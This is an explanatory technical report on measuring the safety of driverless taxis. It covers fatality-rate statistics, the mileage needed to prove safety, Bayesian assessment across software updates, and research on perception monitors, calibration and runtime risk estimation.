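Sixteen of the assessments proposed remedies without working out how large the risks were. An agency that doesn't know the size of its risks has no sound basis for deciding which remedy to pay for first.

The agencies blamed the short deadline and the lack of past data on a quickly changing technology. Another reason was that most of them followed a template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that did not ask for likelihoods. A revised template in August 2024 fixed most of the problems that GAO had found, but it still did not ask for likelihoods.

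The audit bears only indirectly on driverless cars. It covered whole sectors rather than particular machines, and GAO did not identify which sector had which failings. It also defined likelihood in computer-security terms, as the probability that a threat can exploit a vulnerability. An agency worried about AI that fails without an attacker would have had the same difficulty applying that definition as the engineers who assessed the taxi with SP 800-30.

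GAO recommended that DHS promptly add the missing steps to its guidance. DHS agreed and set a target date of March 31, 2025. The president revoked the executive order behind the assessments in January 2025, and the government later paused related work on infrastructure policy for a review. GAO still lists the recommendation as open, and as of February 2026, DHS expected to finish by March 31, 2027.

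## How much evidence a rare failure requires

The federal agencies that left likelihoods out of their AI assessments cited a lack of past data. A driverless taxi company collects plenty of data on scrapes and sudden stops but very little on deaths, and probability theory can be used to calculate how much it would need.

### A fleet with no fatal crash

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles and nobody has died. Let F be the unknown chance of a death in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the chance of n miles in a row without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for a small F is very close to e^(−Fn). A high F would make such a clean record unlikely. Statisticians therefore pick a confidence level C, rule out every F that would produce the record less than 1 − C of the time, and keep the largest value left:

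e^(−Fn) = 1 − C, so F = −ln(1 − C) / n

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate is −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n deaths per mile. After 30 million miles without a death, the bound is one death per 10 million miles, which is about ten times the US average. The fleet may be far safer than that, but 30 million miles are too few to tell.

Here, 95% confidence means that a fleet with a failure rate above the bound would have produced a clean record at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the fleet is safe enough.

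Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, used the formula to ask how many miles a fleet would need. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so the fleet would have to drive

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo's passed 200 million miles without a driver in February 2026, according to Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, an actuarial paper.

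The required mileage depends on which human drivers the fleet has to match. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates a fatality rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles. The table adds rates for other years and places, taken from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026).

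| Human drivers | Deaths per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| US, 2021 | 1.38 | 217 million |
| US, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| Arizona, first quarter of 2026 | 1.55 | 193 million |
| Massachusetts, first quarter of 2026 | 0.49 | 611 million |

A fleet that drove 250 million miles without a death would pass a comparison with drivers in 2021 or in Arizona, but not with drivers in 2026 or in Massachusetts. The state rates are early projections for a single quarter, and the Massachusetts rate is based on only 68 deaths.

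If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the fleet would need about 465 million miles to support the same claim against the 2026 rate.

### Proving that a car is better than a human driver

The calculation so far supports only the claim that a fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers. Showing that the fleet is 20% safer takes far more driving, because its death count has to be clearly lower than theirs.

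Over 5 billion miles, human drivers at the 2013 rate would be involved in about 54 deaths, and a fleet that was 20% safer in about 43. Chance typically moves a count of 43 up or down by its square root, or 6.6. For 95% confidence, the gap has to be 1.645 times as large as that, which is 11 deaths, and 54 − 43 is 11. With H for the human rate and A for the improvement, the formula in Kalra and Paddock comes to:

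n = (1 − A) × 1.645² / (A² × H)

The result is 4.97 billion miles for 2013 and 5.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Because the improvement, A, is squared, halving it more than quadruples the mileage.

After 5 billion miles, a fleet that really was 20% safer would still fail the test half the time, because by chance it would have a few more deaths than expected. To pass four times out of five, it would have to drive 11 billion miles if compared with the 2013 death rate, or 12 billion with the 2026 rate. A fleet that was only 5% safer would need 215 billion. Large improvements take far fewer miles to show, roughly 1.2 billion for a fleet that halved the 2026 death rate.

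These figures treat the human rate as exactly known. Kalra and Paddock point out that the rate is an estimate and has been changing for decades (it was 1.73 in 1994), so a proper comparison would take even more miles.

Counting injuries, which are more common than deaths, would require fewer miles, but a low injury rate would not establish a low death rate. Police reports recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, and a fleet could show that its rate was no higher by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. Human drivers injure about 70 people for each one they kill, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio from software. A car that never tailgates but on rare occasions fails to detect a pedestrian could have a low injury rate and a high death rate.

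### What the calculation assumes

The 3/n bound makes four assumptions, none of which is quite true of a robotaxi fleet: the death rate is the same on every mile, each mile is independent of the others, the software does not change, and future roads resemble past ones.

If the rate varies, the bound still applies to the average over the miles driven. Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles without a death, 30 million of them on wet nights. The upper bound is then one death per 100 million miles overall but ten per 100 million on wet nights, and the higher bound is the relevant one for a passenger taking a taxi on a wet night.

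Roads matter because the average death rate depends on the mix of driving conditions. If a car's true rate were 8 deaths per 100 million miles on wet nights and 0.2 at other times, and 10% of its miles were on wet nights, its average would be 0.98, slightly better than human drivers. If the company expanded to a city where that share was 30%, the average there would be 2.54, even though the car drove just as well in each condition.

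Cars that share software and maps can also share failures. Suppose a faulty map release typically led to three fatal crashes, each killing one person, before engineers withdrew it. A clean record would then put an upper limit of 3/n on the rate of faulty releases but 9/n on the rate of deaths, and the 294 million miles required would rise to about 880 million. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this kind of dependence. An assessor states how confident they are that one failure makes the next more likely, or less likely, and the calculation takes account of that.

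Software updates are the biggest obstacle to accumulating enough miles. Under the guidance in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. Each version then accumulates 12 million miles. Even with no deaths, the company could not claim a rate below 25 deaths per 100 million miles for that version, about 25 times the human rate. Discarding all earlier miles seems too strict when an update changes only how the car parks, but counting them in full would be reckless after engineers retrain the perception network.

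### Many rare hazards

The heavy tail of road hazards that Koopman and Widen described also limits how much engineers gain by fixing the problems they find.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, and a car meets each kind once in a billion miles on average. It then meets some hazard once in a million miles. If one encounter in 100 with each kind ends in a death, the fleet's rate is one death per 100 million miles, close to that of human drivers. Each kind causes a thousandth of the deaths, so fixing one lowers the rate from 1 to 0.999 deaths per 100 million miles.

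Test driving finds these hazards slowly. In 100 million miles, the chance of encountering a given kind of hazard at least once is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. The table assumes that engineers notice every kind the fleet encounters, even when nobody is hurt, and fix it perfectly.

| Miles driven | Kinds met at least once | Deaths per 100 million miles after the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95 | 0.90 |
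| 1 billion | 632 | 0.37 |
| 3 billion | 950 | 0.05 |

Engineers can use the Good–Turing method to estimate how often the fleet will encounter new kinds of surprise. After 100 million miles, about 90 kinds would have appeared exactly once. Dividing 90 by the miles driven gives an estimated rate of 0.9 new kinds per million miles. The method requires the company to log every surprise, including harmless ones, and to sort them sensibly into kinds.

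Because road driving produces evidence slowly, developers often stage difficult scenarios in simulation or on a track. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, warn that this can find many faults yet barely improve safety. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. A single bug that causes a failure every five years causes as many failures as 1,000 of those. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the five-year bug first, while a search for unusual scenarios may find dozens of the rarer ones.

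They conclude that neither method is always better. If most of the risk comes from a few common faults, driving enough miles will reveal them. If the risk is spread over thousands of rare faults, as in the example above, staged scenarios may be the only practical way to find them before people are hurt. But testers can use a pass rate on staged scenarios to estimate risk on the road only if they know how often each scenario occurs there and how closely the simulator matches reality.

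### The same risk score for different states of knowledge

If one fleet of cars has driven a billion miles with ten deaths and another has driven 100 million miles with one, the best estimate for both is one death per 100 million miles.

Even if that rate were exactly right, the number of deaths in the next 100 million miles would depend on chance. The probability would be 37% for no deaths, 37% for one, and 26% for two or more. This aleatory uncertainty is the same for both fleets. Epistemic uncertainty, which is about the rate itself, is much greater for the second fleet. The 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles for the first fleet and from 0.03 to 5.6 for the second.

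A risk matrix doesn't show that difference. Under the Pentagon's MIL-STD-882E, an engineer would estimate the chance that a given car kills someone during its life. If each car lasts 250,000 miles, the best estimate is 0.0025 for both fleets, so both hazards are classed as Occasional and Catastrophic and go in the same High-risk cell. The first fleet's interval, 0.0012 to 0.0046, falls entirely within that cell. The second fleet's runs from 0.00006 to 0.014 and spans three likelihood classes, from Remote to Probable.

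Even when two fleets have the same expected deaths, the width of the interval matters because officials can let a fleet grow in stages. It would be reasonable to compare only expected deaths if officials had to approve each fleet once and for all. If both fleets expanded to 10 billion miles at once, the intervals imply 48 to 184 deaths for the first and 3 to 557 for the second. Keeping the second fleet small for another few hundred million miles could prevent most of the deaths at the high end of its range, while the same delay would reveal little about the first.

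Printing the interval next to the risk score would take almost no effort. But an interval computed this way still depends on the assumptions that rates are constant and miles are independent, and it does not account for changes absent from the data, such as a new type of e-scooter.

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, treat that last problem as a third type of uncertainty, ontological uncertainty, in which the model leaves out something that matters. They compare it to predicting the orbits of two planets when there is an undiscovered third. More observations would refine the estimates for the first two, but the predictions would keep going wrong until someone added the third to the model. Gansch and Adee, who work for the car supplier Bosch, consider this type the main cause of the heavy-tail problem in automated driving. They doubt that designers can do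 much to protect against it in advance and put more hope in monitoring vehicles in service and correcting the model.

### Starting from prior knowledge

A company usually has simulation results, track tests and engineering analyses of its car, as well as a count of miles driven without a death. Bayesian statistics can combine all of this evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible death rates, and updates it as the miles accumulate.

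A full prior needs a probability for every possible rate, and nobody has grounds for that much detail. With few or no deaths in the data, the parts that the assessor made up can determine the answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". The method then gives the least favourable result across all priors that fit the statement.

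In their example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers in 2013, so ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. The company wants to show with 95% probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, whose rate is p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The least favourable prior gives a 90% chance that the car only just meets its goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver. Such a car is hard to detect because it can go a long way without a death.

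The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1, and 95% probability requires 19 to 1. Each clean mile multiplies the odds by about e^(p − ε), so the distance needed is

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. But if the assessor starts with only 10% confidence that the goal has been met, the odds have to rise from 9 to 1 against to 19 to 1 in favour, and the required distance rises to 476 million miles.

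An assessor's confidence before the road test therefore changes the number of miles required by about 400 million. In older safety systems, such as nuclear shutdown equipment, an assessor might base 90% confidence on experience with similar designs that engineers had checked in the same way. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system, which has no learned components and brings the vehicle to a safe stop, could justify the same confidence in a driverless car. Such a backup would help with a sensor failure, but much less if it also had to recognise the road worker's sign to know that it should stop. A regulator would also have to ask who chose the 90%, since the company seeking permission usually has most of the evidence.

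One death changes the result drastically, because the least favourable prior now makes the good car almost perfect, with one death per quadrillion miles. Any death is then strong evidence that the car is not the good one. After one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. An assessor who began by treating all rates as equally likely would need 1.2 billion.

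Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, is not the worst case for a different one, such as what average rate to expect. An assessor who reuses the first prior for the second question gets an answer that is too favourable.

Crude records cause a similar problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a runtime monitor that either allows the car's plan or intervenes. In their illustration, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. A basic log might record only that there were four errors, without distinguishing needless braking from a missed pedestrian. They found that assessors who try to use such a log conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic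 conclusions.

### How far old miles count for new software

The same method can give partial credit for miles driven before an update. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles on version A, just enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. The company then installs version B, and the assessor has to say how confident they are that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed on version B |
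|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt that version B is no worse than version A adds 19 million miles to the requirement. If the confidence is only 80%, B needs more miles than A did, because the assessor had 90% confidence that A met its design goal but has claimed only that B is probably no worse than A. The remaining 20% includes the possibility that B is slightly more dangerous than a human driver. An assessor with direct evidence about B, such as a full set of repeated simulation tests, could add it to the prior and would need fewer miles.

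Beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles on the old version (A) can increase the miles required on the new version (B). This happens because the prior allows for the possibility that A was almost perfect and B is not, and a long failure-free record on A makes that possibility more plausible.

The same question arises when a car moves to new roads or conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the paper assumes 90% confidence that summer is no worse. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as only about 120 in summer. More winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer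 is no worse. The paper leaves software updates for later work.

Jang approaches the problem as an insurer would. His model gives each city and each software version its own effect on the crash rate, and pulls estimates based on little data towards the overall average. Applied to Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, it gave a city's own record a weight of between 12% and 46%, with the rest coming from the wider data. It also predicted better than treating each city separately. This approach is sensible for setting a premium, but it has a weakness as a safety check on an update, because the estimate for a new version with few miles will be close to those for older versions even if the update introduced a fatal flaw.

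### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the likelihood of reactor accidents that had never happened. They broke each accident into steps with known or measurable probabilities, then combined those probabilities. A large US study of reactor safety established this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, in 1975.

The estimate that the taxis would hit one road worker a year was a small assessment of this type, with a single guess for each step. Engineers can instead give each step a range. If the chance of failing to slow is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the taxis would hit between one worker every ten years and ten workers a year. Unlike a single risk score, these ranges show which measurement would reduce the uncertainty most.

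In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues adapted the method for general-purpose AI systems. Like Khlaaf, they argue that failure rates for parts do not carry over to AI. An engineer can look up how often the transformers in a power grid fail, but a neural network does not divide into such parts, and retraining can change its behaviour.

The assessor therefore works through a list of a system's aspects, such as what it can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and asks how each could contribute to harm. The assessor traces each path both forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm. The assessor then assigns likelihood and severity to broad bands, each typically covering a factor of ten, and records the evidence and assumptions behind every choice, so that a reviewer who disagrees with a result can find the assumption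 responsible. But the choice of band is still a judgement, and documenting it carefully does not make it more accurate.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who held a workshop with 22 experts, raise a more basic objection to the classical method in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The method assumes that engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor, which has known parts and limited operating conditions, but not for AI systems that work in open-ended environments. The paper describes the adapted framework as "robust and defensible", though Wisakanto is an author of both papers.

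A driverless car's hazards are harder to list in advance than a reactor's but easier than a chatbot's. Its operational design domain limits where it goes, and engineers can trace an error from camera to brakes. But it drives on public streets, where it may meet hazards that engineers did not foresee. If nobody had thought of hand-held signs, the calculation would have left out the road worker's accident. Measuring deaths against total mileage is useful because it includes deaths whose causes nobody predicted and avoids the hazard-by-hazard judgement that Koopman and Widen criticise.

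Jackson and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to combine several risk models, how to gather expert estimates, how to check that a model is right, and who should keep it up to date. They focus mainly on AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, but risk models for cars are hard to check too. If an assessor estimates that a hazard kills one person in every 300 million to 3 billion miles, a fleet would have to drive about 900 million miles without such a death to rule out even the highest rate in that range.

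## Experiments on learned perception and on risk computed while driving

When a car is 20 metres from a pedestrian who may be about to step off the kerb, the risk depends on the car's speed, what the pedestrian does next and whether the software has detected her. All three can change within a second, so a death rate per 100 million miles is of little use for judging that risk. Researchers have tested, mostly on recorded images and in simulators, how well a car's software can estimate it.

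### What the car has to compute

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) and there is a 2% chance that the pedestrian is about to step out. If she does, the car cannot stop in time. On the severity scale used earlier, where hitting a pedestrian scores 1,000 points, the risk is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 points. At 13 m/s the car could stop in about 18 metres, and the risk from this pedestrian would be close to zero. Engineers who assess the car before release can allow for an average pedestrian at an average kerb, but they can't know where this one will be standing or how fast the car will be going when it reaches her.

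Engineers cannot list every situation in advance. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (Gleirscher, 2017) combined just 10 causal factors, including bad weather, a sensor fault and low fuel, and got 7,128 possible risk states with 51,984 transitions between them. Those states record that an obstacle is in the car's path, but not exactly where it is or which way it is moving.

The car has to keep estimating its own speed and position, the likely paths of other road users, the reliability of its perception, and the time it has left to act. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne, 2019) proposed passing uncertainty from each stage of the software to the next. Perception software would output its uncertainty about each object, prediction software would add its uncertainty about where the object was going, and the planner would choose a path that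 kept the chance of a collision below a set limit. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) combines uncertainty about other road users with the severity of a collision, and lets engineers assign different severities to frontal and side impacts.

Simpler measures leave out the uncertainty. Time to collision is the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If one car follows another at the same speed, 5 metres behind, the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is infinite, although even light braking by the leading car could cause a crash. Time headway, the gap divided by the following car's speed, reveals that danger. But *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving* (2023) criticises both measures as deterministic, because they do not allow for the several ways a scene could develop.

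### Delay and stopping distance

A car that has to stop first travels at full speed while its sensors, software and brakes respond, and only then slows down. With speed v, delay t and braking b, it needs

d = vt + v² / 2b

At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², that comes to 4.5 + 18.75 = 23.25 metres.

If the delay is 0.5 seconds instead, the car travels 7.5 metres before it starts to brake. An object 23.25 metres away is then only 15.75 metres ahead, and the car hits it at

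√(15² − 2 × 6 × 15.75) = 6 m/s

or 13 mph. The extra 0.2 seconds costs only 3 metres, but a braking car covers its last 3 metres while slowing from 6 m/s to zero. Even 0.05 seconds of extra delay would mean an impact at 3 m/s.

Pavlitska and colleagues list late perception among the hazards of neural networks. Their safety goal is to deliver perception results within "safety-critical deadlines", but they don't say what the deadlines are. No single deadline would suit every car, because the time available depends on speed, grip and how far ahead the car can detect objects.

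In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, extended this kind of calculation to moving traffic in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the car behind, v_f the speed of the car in front and ρ the response time. The formula assumes a bad case. During the response time the rear car accelerates at a, and afterwards it brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that anyone expects of it.

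Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s. The rear car has a response time of ρ = 0.3 s, accelerates at up to a = 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at b_min = 6 m/s² or harder. The front car can brake at up to b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car must then stay at least 10.8 metres back. A response time of 0.5 s raises that distance to 15 metres. If the response time stays at 0.3 s but engineers assume that the front car can brake at only 6 m/s², the distance falls to 6.1 metres. The required distance therefore depends heavily on how hard they assume the other car can brake.

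IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers those assumptions. It adopts the idea, from RSS and similar models, that a safety calculation needs explicit limits on what other road users might reasonably do. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the assumptions a developer must consider, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. It does not require the RSS formula or fix the values, so two companies could follow it and still keep different distances.

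The RSS formula also takes the position and speed of the car in front as given. If the perception software misses that car, there is no value to enter for v_f.

### Missed frames in a row

Developers usually score a detector on single images, or frames. Suppose a detector examines 10 frames a second and misses a visible pedestrian in 1% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in any given five consecutive frames (half a second) is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion.

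If the misses instead come in runs, and the detector loses the pedestrian for a full second once every 100 seconds, it still misses 1% of frames and gets the same score. But the chance that it misses all five frames in a given half second is 6 in 1,000. If a fleet had 20,000 encounters a year in which a car had only half a second to notice someone, misses in runs would cause 120 failures a year, while independent misses would cause one in 500,000 years.

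The calculation of sensor failures by Werling and colleagues also depended on misses being independent, but across different sensors at the same moment. In both cases, engineers cannot calculate the risk of the whole car from the scores of its parts unless they also know how the failures cluster. A perception standard that set only a maximum miss rate per frame would treat the two detectors as equally safe.

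Consecutive misses are plausible because the usual causes of a miss last longer than one frame. A parked van can hide a cyclist for several seconds, and darkness lasts for hours.

### Darkness, weather and the price of fewer misses

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night. Mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell by as much as 62.9% at night. The least robust detector kept about 69% of its clear-weather score on average across the four conditions.

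These figures show how far performance can fall in conditions missing from the training data. They don't estimate how a robotaxi performs at night, since a company that runs one would train it on night images. Some of the fall may be due to different streets and cameras, because the training images came from American roads and the test images from Switzerland. Performance fell most for buses, but the test set had only 23 buses in fog and 57 at night.

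A detector attaches a score to every possible object and discards those below a threshold. Lowering the threshold recovers some missed objects but lets in more false ones. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured that trade-off for an existing detector that they did not retrain. They allowed it to miss 20% of the objects in an image on average, and set the threshold by a method called conformal risk control. With n test images and an average miss share R, it chooses the highest threshold for which

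(nR + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.20

Adding 1 amounts to assuming that the detector will miss everything in the next image. With 99 test images, the average share missed must be at most 19.2% for the method to guarantee an average of at most 20% on new images. The guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same mix of conditions as the test images.

That proviso did not hold at night, when the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects using a threshold set on clear days. Taylor and colleagues brought the miss rate back within the 20% limit by setting separate thresholds for night images, but the detector then made 43 to 117 false detections per image. Dealing with bad weather in a second set of images led to only 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

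A car could not brake for all 117 falsely detected objects. A real car would combine cameras with other sensors and ignore objects that appeared in only one frame, which would remove many of the false detections. However, waiting for a second or third frame adds to the delay in the braking calculation. The car would also need a way to choose the right threshold for the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably detect fog.

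They propose letting engineers state the price of a miss directly. If missing an object is λ times as bad as a false alarm, and p is the probability that a detection is real, discarding it has an expected cost of λp and keeping it costs 1 − p. The car should therefore keep the detection when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If missing a real object is 99 times as bad as a false detection, the car should keep every detection with at least a 1% chance of being real. This rule works only if p, the estimated probability that a detection is real, is calibrated. The team has not yet reported a full test of the rule.

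### Whether confidence scores are accurate

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the detections it scores at 80% are real objects. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a camera detector and a lidar detector. They used nuScenes, a public set of recorded city drives, and then a version of it with ten kinds of artificial corruption at three strengths. They also tested two corrections, both tuned on uncorrupted data. The first adjusts each score to fit the detector's measured accuracy. The second also varies the adjustment according to how closely an object resembles those in the training data.

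| Detector and data | Gap with no correction | With the simple correction | With the similarity measure added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, uncorrupted | 8.6 points | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Camera, corrupted | 13.0 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Lidar, uncorrupted | 15.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Lidar, corrupted | 22.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

Both corrections helped a lot, including on the corrupted data. But after the simple correction, the lidar detector's gap was almost four times as large on corrupted data as on uncorrupted data, and measuring similarity reduced that difference only a little. Measuring similarity helped more when the team tuned the camera detector's corrections in Boston and tested them in Singapore, where it cut the gap from 5.1 points to 3.6.

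The similarity measure took about 9 milliseconds to compute, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 13 centimetres. A simpler version took 0.6 milliseconds and was almost as accurate, so computing time is a minor obstacle here.

A more serious problem is that calibration covers only the objects a detector reports. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no confidence score to correct, so a car with well-calibrated scores could still hit that person.

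### Monitors that look for missed objects

A runtime monitor for perception therefore has to look for signs of a missed object outside the list of detections. Many researchers have looked for unfamiliar inputs, on the theory that a network is most likely to fail on images unlike its training images. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested that theory on 2,693 ordinary photographs of people. Their detector found 64.3% of the people. They then let various monitors, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate, reject images as unsafe, and counted the people found in the remaining images.

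Three monitors that looked for unfamiliar inputs raised the share only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. The team's own monitor, trained on examples of the detector's failures, raised it to 84.5%. This monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of a second, general-purpose vision network and rejects the image when the two disagree.

The likely explanation is that most of the misses were in familiar kinds of photograph, such as those where a person was small or partly hidden. A monitor that checks only for unusual images has no basis for rejecting these. The new monitor's advantage shrank on unusual images such as sketches and tattoos, where it averaged 34.2% across six groups and the best of the others averaged 32.8%. On photographs with rain, snow or fog, the figures were 71.4% and 68.3%.

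None of these were driving images. A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a car. At 10 frames a second, a car that reacted to each frame separately would have about 30 false alarms a minute.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor for a lidar detector and tested it on driving data from 150 nuScenes scenes of 20 seconds each. The monitor reads summaries of the detector's internal signals over four successive frames. The researchers considered road users in a strip reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side, and counted a miss whenever the detector failed to place one within 3 metres of its true position. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained at least one miss.

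Engineers can make the monitor more sensitive, but false alarms increase. The counts below follow from the rates that Yatbaz and colleagues report.

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Frames with a miss that it lets through | False alarms among 5,101 good frames | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 1,219 (24%) | 27% |
| 80% | 184 | 2,561 (50%) | 22% |
| 95% | 46 | 3,872 (76%) | 18% |

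Random alarms would be correct 15% of the time, because 15% of frames contain a miss. At the 80% setting, the monitor would raise about 51 false alarms per minute of driving. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an extra low-compute signal to combine with other evidence, and they say it should not serve as a safety mechanism by itself.

The monitor needs little computing time: its final stage took 0.16 milliseconds, and summarising the signals took less than 1 millisecond. But nuScenes has labels for only two frames a second, and a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres between labelled frames. The team did not measure how quickly the monitor would raise an alarm once a run of misses began.

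Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether the monitor could predict a miss in advance. Given one frame with a miss and one without, a version of the monitor ranked them correctly 69% of the time, whether the miss was in the current frame or 1.5 seconds later. The monitor may be predicting later misses, but Yatbaz and colleagues note that persistent errors could also explain the result. If the detector misses a cyclist now and still misses her 1.5 seconds later, recognising the first miss is enough to predict the second. The result is therefore indirect evidence that misses come in runs.

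The detector's confidence ranked such pairs correctly only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. Crowded scenes had more misses, but they also had more objects that the detector detected with high confidence.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper about robots, compares a monitor's false-alarm rate with its average time to detect a failure, counting only the failures it detects. A monitor that quickly caught one obvious failure and missed nine others would have a short average detection time, so a buyer or regulator would also need to know how many failures the monitor missed.

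### Computing risk in a simulator

Other researchers have gone beyond perception and had a simulated car recompute its overall risk as it drove. Several used CARLA, an open-source simulator of streets, vehicles, weather and sensors.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes an automated parking test in which a script changed the weather during the drive. The car fed the weather, road type and its own speed into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. The network updated its confidence value as conditions changed, which a risk matrix can't do. The value's accuracy depends on the probabilities in the network, which come from expert judgement or simulation data, so an expert's wrong estimate about fog would carry over into every update.

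Computing risk can also take too long. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), the planner maps risk over a square 64 metres across, divided into 1,024 by 1,024 cells, each about 6 centimetres wide. It was designed to make a new decision every 0.15 seconds, but the software ran slower than real time. This did no harm in CARLA, because the simulated traffic could be paused until the computation finished. On a road, the extra time would count as delay in the braking formula.

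A car can save time by skipping calculations that can't change its decision. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) tests a car with a fast controller on board and a slower, more capable vision model in the cloud. The car simulates what it would do under several readings of the scene, and consults the cloud only if the answer could change its plan. At a crossroads with moving obstacles, where the car had to choose between following a vehicle and overtaking it, this cut the journey time by more than 26% compared with a rival method. The shorter journey is a gain in efficiency but little evidence of safety. A car that needs the cloud to resolve a dangerous ambiguity also needs a working network connection.

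### NIST's measurement work

NIST has worked on several of these problems, mainly by developing ways to measure them. In *Lessons Learned from the NIST Automated Vehicle Program*, Vassilev (2024) used a detector that draws a box around each object and a second, dashed box to show its uncertainty about the object's position. From far away and at high speed, the detector did not separate a car from a truck ahead. Closer in, it detected both but labelled the truck a car and a bush a person, and its uncertainty boxes were still large. When the vehicle was close and moving slowly, the detector identified more objects correctly, and the uncertainty boxes around the nearest ones shrank.

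This matters for stopping distance because the detector's output was least certain when the car was moving fast and far away, which is when an early decision to brake would help most. But this is one illustrated example in which distance and speed changed together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Vassilev listed measuring that relationship as a next step.

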